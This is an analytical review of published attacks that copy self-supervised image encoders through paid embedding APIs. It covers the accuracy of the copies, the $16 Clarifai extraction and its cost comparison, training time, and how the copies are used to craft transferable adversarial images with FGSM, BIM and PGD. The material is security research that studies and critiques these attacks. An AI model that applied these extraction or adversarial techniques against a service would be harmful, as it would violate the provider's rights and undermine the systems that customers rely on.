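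| Task | Target | Copy | Ratio | Copy's errors per target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 90.2% | 98% | 1.2 |
| SVHN | 79.4% | 71.5% | 90% | 1.4 |
| STL10 | 94.9% | 85.8% | 90% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR10 | 90.3% | 80.0% | 89% | 2.1 |
| CIFAR100 | 71.45% | 57.0% | 80% | 1.5 |

The copy is nearly as accurate as the target on clothing but more than 14 points worse on CIFAR100, which has 100 classes. The ratio also understates the gap on tasks that the target does well. On STL10, the copy makes almost three times as many mistakes as the target, even though the ratio is 90%.

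Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, is a poor test of a copy, because an attacker who tested on nothing else could easily mistake a nearly useless copy for a good one. One copy, trained with squared error on 50,000 pictures from ImageNet's test set, scored 13.1% on STL10, where guessing gives 10%, but 82.1% on Fashion-MNIST, or 89% of the target's accuracy. Across the 11 copies of this encoder, accuracy on CIFAR100 ranged from 17.2% to 57.0%, while ten scored at least 82% on Fashion-MNIST.

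### Uneven gains from more queries

Dziedzic and colleagues also made InfoNCE copies with fewer queries, again using pictures from ImageNet's training set.

| Queries | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 | STL10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 65.2% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 62.1% | 88.5% |
| 100,000 | 68.1% | 38.9% | 63.1% | 61.5% | 89.0% |
| 200,000 | 79.0% | 53.4% | 81.2% | 48.3% | 90.5% |
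| 250,000 | 80.0% | 57.0% | 85.8% | 71.5% | 90.2% |

Using five times as many queries raised accuracy by 22 points on CIFAR100 and by less than 2 on Fashion-MNIST. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 queries added 4 points on CIFAR100 and slightly lowered accuracy on STL10, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 added 14 points on CIFAR100 and 18 on STL10. Gains usually shrink with each doubling of the data, so something else may have changed between these runs, such as the number of weight updates.

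The SVHN results are odder still. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 48.3% when the queries doubled to 200,000, then rose to 71.5% with only a quarter more. SVHN has 26,032 test images, so the choice of test images explains only about 0.3 points of variation. The 200,000-query copy was otherwise good, with the highest Fashion-MNIST accuracy of all. Either it happened to learn features unsuited to digits or its probe's training went wrong. Dziedzic and colleagues report one figure per setting, without the spread between runs, so the 71.5% could be as unrepresentative as the 48.3%.

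Squared error gave even less regular results. Accuracy on STL10 was 49.5% with 50,000 queries, 27.1% with 100,000 and 47.8% with 200,000. On CIFAR100, accuracy never rose above 23% with ImageNet pictures. InfoNCE was better on every task at all three query counts, except on SVHN at 200,000.

An attacker who cares about one task may do better by querying with images similar to that task's. A copy trained with squared error on 50,000 CIFAR10 images reached 75.7% on CIFAR10 and 43.9% on CIFAR100, beating the InfoNCE copy made with 100,000 ImageNet images on both. However, it reached only 27.3% on STL10, so it was a poor general-purpose encoder.

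In their conclusion, Dziedzic and colleagues say the copy is within 1% of the target on Fashion-MNIST and up to 17% behind on CIFAR100. Their results differ slightly. With 250,000 queries, the gap is 1.7 points on Fashion-MNIST and 14.5 on CIFAR100. With 200,000, it is 1.4 and 18.1 points.

These figures make it hard to estimate how many queries would close the gap. Accuracy on CIFAR100 was still rising at 250,000 queries, and sending all of ImageNet would cost only about $156 today, so an attacker could try it.

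### Google's ImageNet encoder

StolenEncoder (Liu and colleagues) and RDA (Wu and colleagues) both copied another ResNet50, which Google had trained on ImageNet with SimCLR. Both report much higher ratios than Dziedzic and colleagues. StolenEncoder used 64,058 pictures from STL10, with one query per picture. RDA used 40,000 pictures from Tiny ImageNet, with ten views per picture, making 400,000 queries. Its surrogate was a ResNet18.

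The last column below gives, as a baseline, the accuracy of the SimCLR encoder that Liu and colleagues trained on STL10 without querying anything.

| Task | Google's encoder | StolenEncoder copy | StolenEncoder ratio | RDA ratio | Encoder trained on STL10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.2% | 98.7% | 101% | 98% | 97.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.5% | 89.9% | 98% | 99% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 72.7% | 78.6% | 108% | 95% | 57.0% |
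| GTSRB | 75.3% | 77.0% | 102% | 94% | 75.0% |

These ratios run from 94% to 108%, while Dziedzic and colleagues' best copy reached 80% on CIFAR100. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. On Fashion-MNIST, which all three groups used, the ratios are 98%, 98% and 99%. Dziedzic and colleagues' low ratios are mostly on tasks that use photographs of animals, vehicles and other objects, and neither of the other groups reports a task like that for this encoder.

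An ImageNet encoder learns from photographs of objects, so it should be hardest to match on those. Classifying digits, clothing and traffic signs depends much less on that training. Google's encoder beat the small encoder trained on STL10 by only 0.3 points on traffic signs and 1.5 on clothing. The ResNet18 that Liu and colleagues trained on CIFAR10's 50,000 tiny pictures reached 80.7% on traffic signs, which was better than Google's encoder. Accuracy on traffic signs therefore cannot measure what Google's encoder gained from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs.

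The exception is SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. The encoder trained on STL10 scored 16 points below Google's encoder, and the StolenEncoder copy scored 6 points above it. The queries probably helped the copy on this task. But StolenEncoder's copies of much weaker encoders also reached 77% on SVHN, so the copy's 78.6% may have little to do with Google's encoder in particular.

Differences between the test tasks do not fully explain the differences in ratios, which also appear on SVHN alone. There, Dziedzic and colleagues' copy had a ratio of 90%, compared with 95% for RDA and 108% for StolenEncoder. The groups used different losses, query images and classifiers, and StolenEncoder and RDA train on altered views. Determining whether the higher ratios come from better copying or easier tests would require a CIFAR100 result for a StolenEncoder or RDA copy of Google's encoder.

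### Harder tasks and downloaded encoders

Wu and colleagues ran their food and bird tests as part of a smaller experiment that also included Tiny ImageNet. They enlarged or cropped the pictures to 224 pixels across and reported only ratios.

| Task | Classes | Regression | StolenEncoder | Cont-Steal | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 34% | 80% | 92% | 95% |
| Food101 | 101 | 29% | 40% | 79% | 80% |
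| Bird species | 200 | 31% | 45% | 55% | 57% |

Tiny ImageNet and the bird collection both have 200 classes, so the number of classes doesn't explain why one is harder for the copy. Wu and colleagues normally take their query images from Tiny ImageNet, so the copy had probably trained on pictures much like the test images. Telling birds apart depends on small details of plumage and beak, which a copy trained on a general mix of small photographs has little chance to learn. The 57% ratio is hard to interpret without the missing accuracies, because its meaning depends on whether the target names 80% of the birds correctly or only 10%.

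They also copied two public encoders, one from OpenMMLab and one from Hugging Face, as if they were private services. The Hugging Face copy had 100% of its target's accuracy on CIFAR10 and 91% on CIFAR100. The OpenMMLab copy had only 85% of its target's accuracy on CIFAR10, which has ten classes, but oddly had 108% on CIFAR100, which has 100. Perhaps the OpenMMLab encoder itself did badly on CIFAR100 in this setup, which would make it easy to beat, but again there are no accuracies to check.

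Wu and colleagues used downloaded encoders because they did not want to break the law by attacking commercial services. Of the image attacks described here, only StolenEncoder has a result from a live paid service.

### Copying Clarifai's encoder

Liu and colleagues paid Clarifai $16 for embeddings of 5,000 random STL10 images, trained a surrogate encoder on them, and told the company about the weakness.

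| Task | Clarifai | Copy | Ratio | Google's ImageNet encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.4% | 97.0% | 100% | 98.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.6% | 88.2% | 98% | 91.5% |
| SVHN | 67.2% | 68.4% | 102% | 72.7% |
| GTSRB | 61.0% | 58.2% | 95% | 75.3% |

With $16 and no inside knowledge, an attacker could make a copy that replaces the service for these four tasks with little loss, at ratios from 95% to 102%. The largest loss, 2.8 points on traffic signs, means about 360 more mistakes among 12,630 test pictures.

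However, Clarifai's paid encoder was not hard to match on these tasks. Google's free encoder and the free CLIP encoder both beat it on all four, with Google's ahead by 14 points on traffic signs. Even the no-query encoder trained on 2,500 ImageNet pictures scored 10 points higher on traffic signs than Clarifai's encoder and 13 points higher than the copy of it.

Clarifai presumably built its encoder for ordinary photographs, but most of these test pictures are very small. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the copy would do the work customers pay for, such as finding similar photographs in a large collection. It is also unclear how much of Clarifai's behavior the copy reproduced, because Liu and colleagues report neither agreement nor the distance between the two encoders' embeddings.

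Newer image experiments don't always use larger targets. In *BESA*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on encoders trained on collections no harder than ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Text encoders provide a more demanding example. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes work from 2025 in which attackers used only the paid interface to copy commercial text embedding models into local models based on BERT. The copies kept most of the originals' performance at retrieval (finding the documents that match a query). Retrieval is closer than digit recognition to what customers buy, so this result is more encouraging for attackers than another high ratio on MNIST would be. It may not hold for images, because the inputs and encoders are different.

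### Where the $931.60 comes from

Liu and colleagues compare the $16 with $931.60, the cost of using Clarifai's service to train and test their four classifiers. The larger figure follows from the dataset sizes and the price of $3.20 per 1,000 queries.

| Dataset | Training images | Test images | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | $224.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 60,000 | 10,000 | $224.00 |
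| SVHN | 73,257 | 26,032 | $317.72 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | 12,630 | $165.88 |
| Total | 232,466 | 58,662 | $931.61 |

The comparison is between the price of embeddings for 291,128 pictures and the price for 5,000. It does not include what Clarifai spent on its encoder, which is not public. The saving depends on how many pictures the customer wants to embed. Someone with 5,000 pictures would save nothing, someone who wanted only the traffic-sign classifier would save $150, and a company with 10 million pictures would save almost $32,000.

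The attacker's costs leave out the GPU for training the copy and the computer for running it afterward, though both are cheap at this scale. The reported training time of 0.1 hours looks too low. Liu and colleagues' attacks on Google's encoder and CLIP processed about 2,100 surrogate pictures per hour of training, and at that rate 5,000 pictures would take 2.4 hours. Perhaps they used smaller pictures or fewer training passes for Clarifai. Even 2.4 hours would add only about $7 at the GPU price Sha and colleagues assume for their own attack.

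A more serious omission is the free alternative. A customer who wanted these four classifiers could have downloaded Google's encoder and paid Clarifai nothing.

### Training time

Both attack papers also compare the time to copy an encoder with the time to train the original. This comparison is most direct for the small encoders, because Liu and colleagues used the same kind of GPU throughout. Training the CIFAR10 encoder took 12.5 hours, and copying it took 0.12 hours.

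This factor of about 100 comes from using fewer pictures and fewer passes. The original training made 1,000 passes over 50,000 pictures with two views of each, or 100 million views. The copy made 100 passes over 2,500 pictures, using the original and one altered view of each, or 500,000 views. That is 200 times fewer, but the ResNet34 surrogate needs about twice as much computation per picture as the ResNet18 target, which leaves a factor of about 100.

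Training on fewer pictures saves time with or without a target to copy. Training a SimCLR encoder on the same 2,500 pictures should take 5% of 12.5 hours, or about 38 minutes. Compared with training that encoder, using 2,500 queries to make the copy raised accuracy on traffic signs by 8 points and saved about half an hour.

For Google's encoder, Liu and colleagues compare 192 hours of training on a TPU v3, a Google AI chip, with 30.4 hours of copying on one GPU, although hours on different chips are not equivalent. RDA took 10.8 hours. The 192 hours appear to be 128 TPU cores multiplied by the 1.5 hours that Chen and colleagues report for 100 passes over ImageNet. Chen and colleagues also trained encoders for 1,000 passes, so the figure for the released encoder could be ten times as high.

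Correcting for model size reduces CLIP's published training time from 255,744 GPU-hours to roughly 4,000, compared with 53.9 for copying. Even the corrected comparison assumes that the two encoders are equally useful. OpenAI's encoder can handle street scenes, artworks, screenshots and much else, while the copy has been shown only to support classifiers for digits, clothing and traffic signs. High accuracy on MNIST, for example, doesn't show that a model has reproduced CLIP, because a small network trained on labeled digits for a few minutes would beat CLIP's 98.7%.

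A better comparison is with the time it takes to train an encoder that does as well as the copy on the same tasks. Liu and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate. Their SimCLR encoder trained on STL10 took 26.3 hours on the same kind of GPU, half as long as the copy of CLIP took, and was more accurate than that copy on three of the four tasks. It also took slightly less time than the copy of Google's encoder. That copy was more accurate than the STL10 encoder by 1 or 2 points on digits and traffic signs and by 22 points on house numbers, and the two were level on clothing. The STL10 encoder processed smaller pictures, which takes much less computation. But if smaller pictures are good enough for these tasks, there is no reason to use more computation for them.

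Copying may still save a lot of computing time on tasks that need what a large encoder has learned. The closest test is Dziedzic and colleagues' evaluation on CIFAR100, where the copy reached 80% of the target's accuracy after training on about a fifth as many images as the target.

### Using a copy to attack the original

An attacker may also want a copy in order to fool the original with adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes chosen to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Attackers usually find these changes by computing the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels, which requires the weights. An attacker without the original's weights can compute the gradient on a copy instead and hope that the resulting images also fool the original.

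The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes one step:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \ell(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the copy's loss on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\epsilon$ is the most that any pixel may change. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point near $x$.

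Sha and colleagues tested all three on a SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR10, with a linear classifier for STL10's ten classes. They made the copy with Cont-Steal, using STL10 pictures as queries. For comparison, they made adversarial pictures on an unrelated ResNet18 trained on house numbers. The target's accuracy on unaltered pictures was about 73%. The table gives its accuracy on the adversarial pictures, so lower figures mean more successful attacks.

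| Method | Copy, pictures made on copy | Target, pictures made on copy | Target, pictures made on unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 9.7% | 13.1% | 19.4% |
| BIM | 5.4% | 19.2% | 23.5% |
| PGD | 9.2% | 20.3% | 24.6% |

The copy helped with every method, but only by 4 to 6 points. With PGD, pictures made on the copy cut the target's accuracy by 53 points. Pictures made on the unrelated model cut it by 49 points, or 92% as much, and making them required no queries to the target.

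A model trained on house numbers was surprisingly good at finding pictures that fool a classifier of animals and vehicles, possibly because Sha and colleagues allowed large changes to the pixels. They do not give $\epsilon$ for this experiment, and if it was large enough, random noise might have caused many of the same errors. Testing the target on random noise of equal size would show how much the gradients contributed. With a smaller $\epsilon$, both attacks would probably succeed less often, and the copy might show a larger advantage.

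The unrelated model is also a weak baseline. An attacker could take a free ImageNet encoder, fit a linear layer for STL10's classes and use the result to make adversarial images. Its features would be much closer to the target's than those of a model that classifies house numbers, so these images may well be as effective as those made with the copy.

The simplest method worked best against the target, although BIM did more damage to the copy. BIM and PGD probably fit their changes more closely to the copy's particular weights, which the target doesn't share. Attacks should lose less of their effect on the target when the copy is more faithful, so the difference between the first two columns is a rough measure of fidelity. For BIM the difference is 14 points, so this copy and its target still respond quite differently to small changes in a picture.

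Sha and colleagues say a copy could also be used for backdoors and membership inference (determining whether a particular picture was in the training data), but they tested only adversarial images. Their target was a small encoder, and the attacker had pictures from the same dataset used for the classifier's task. Attacking a company's classifier would be harder, because the attacker would also need to know its classes and have labeled examples of them to build a similar classifier on the copy.
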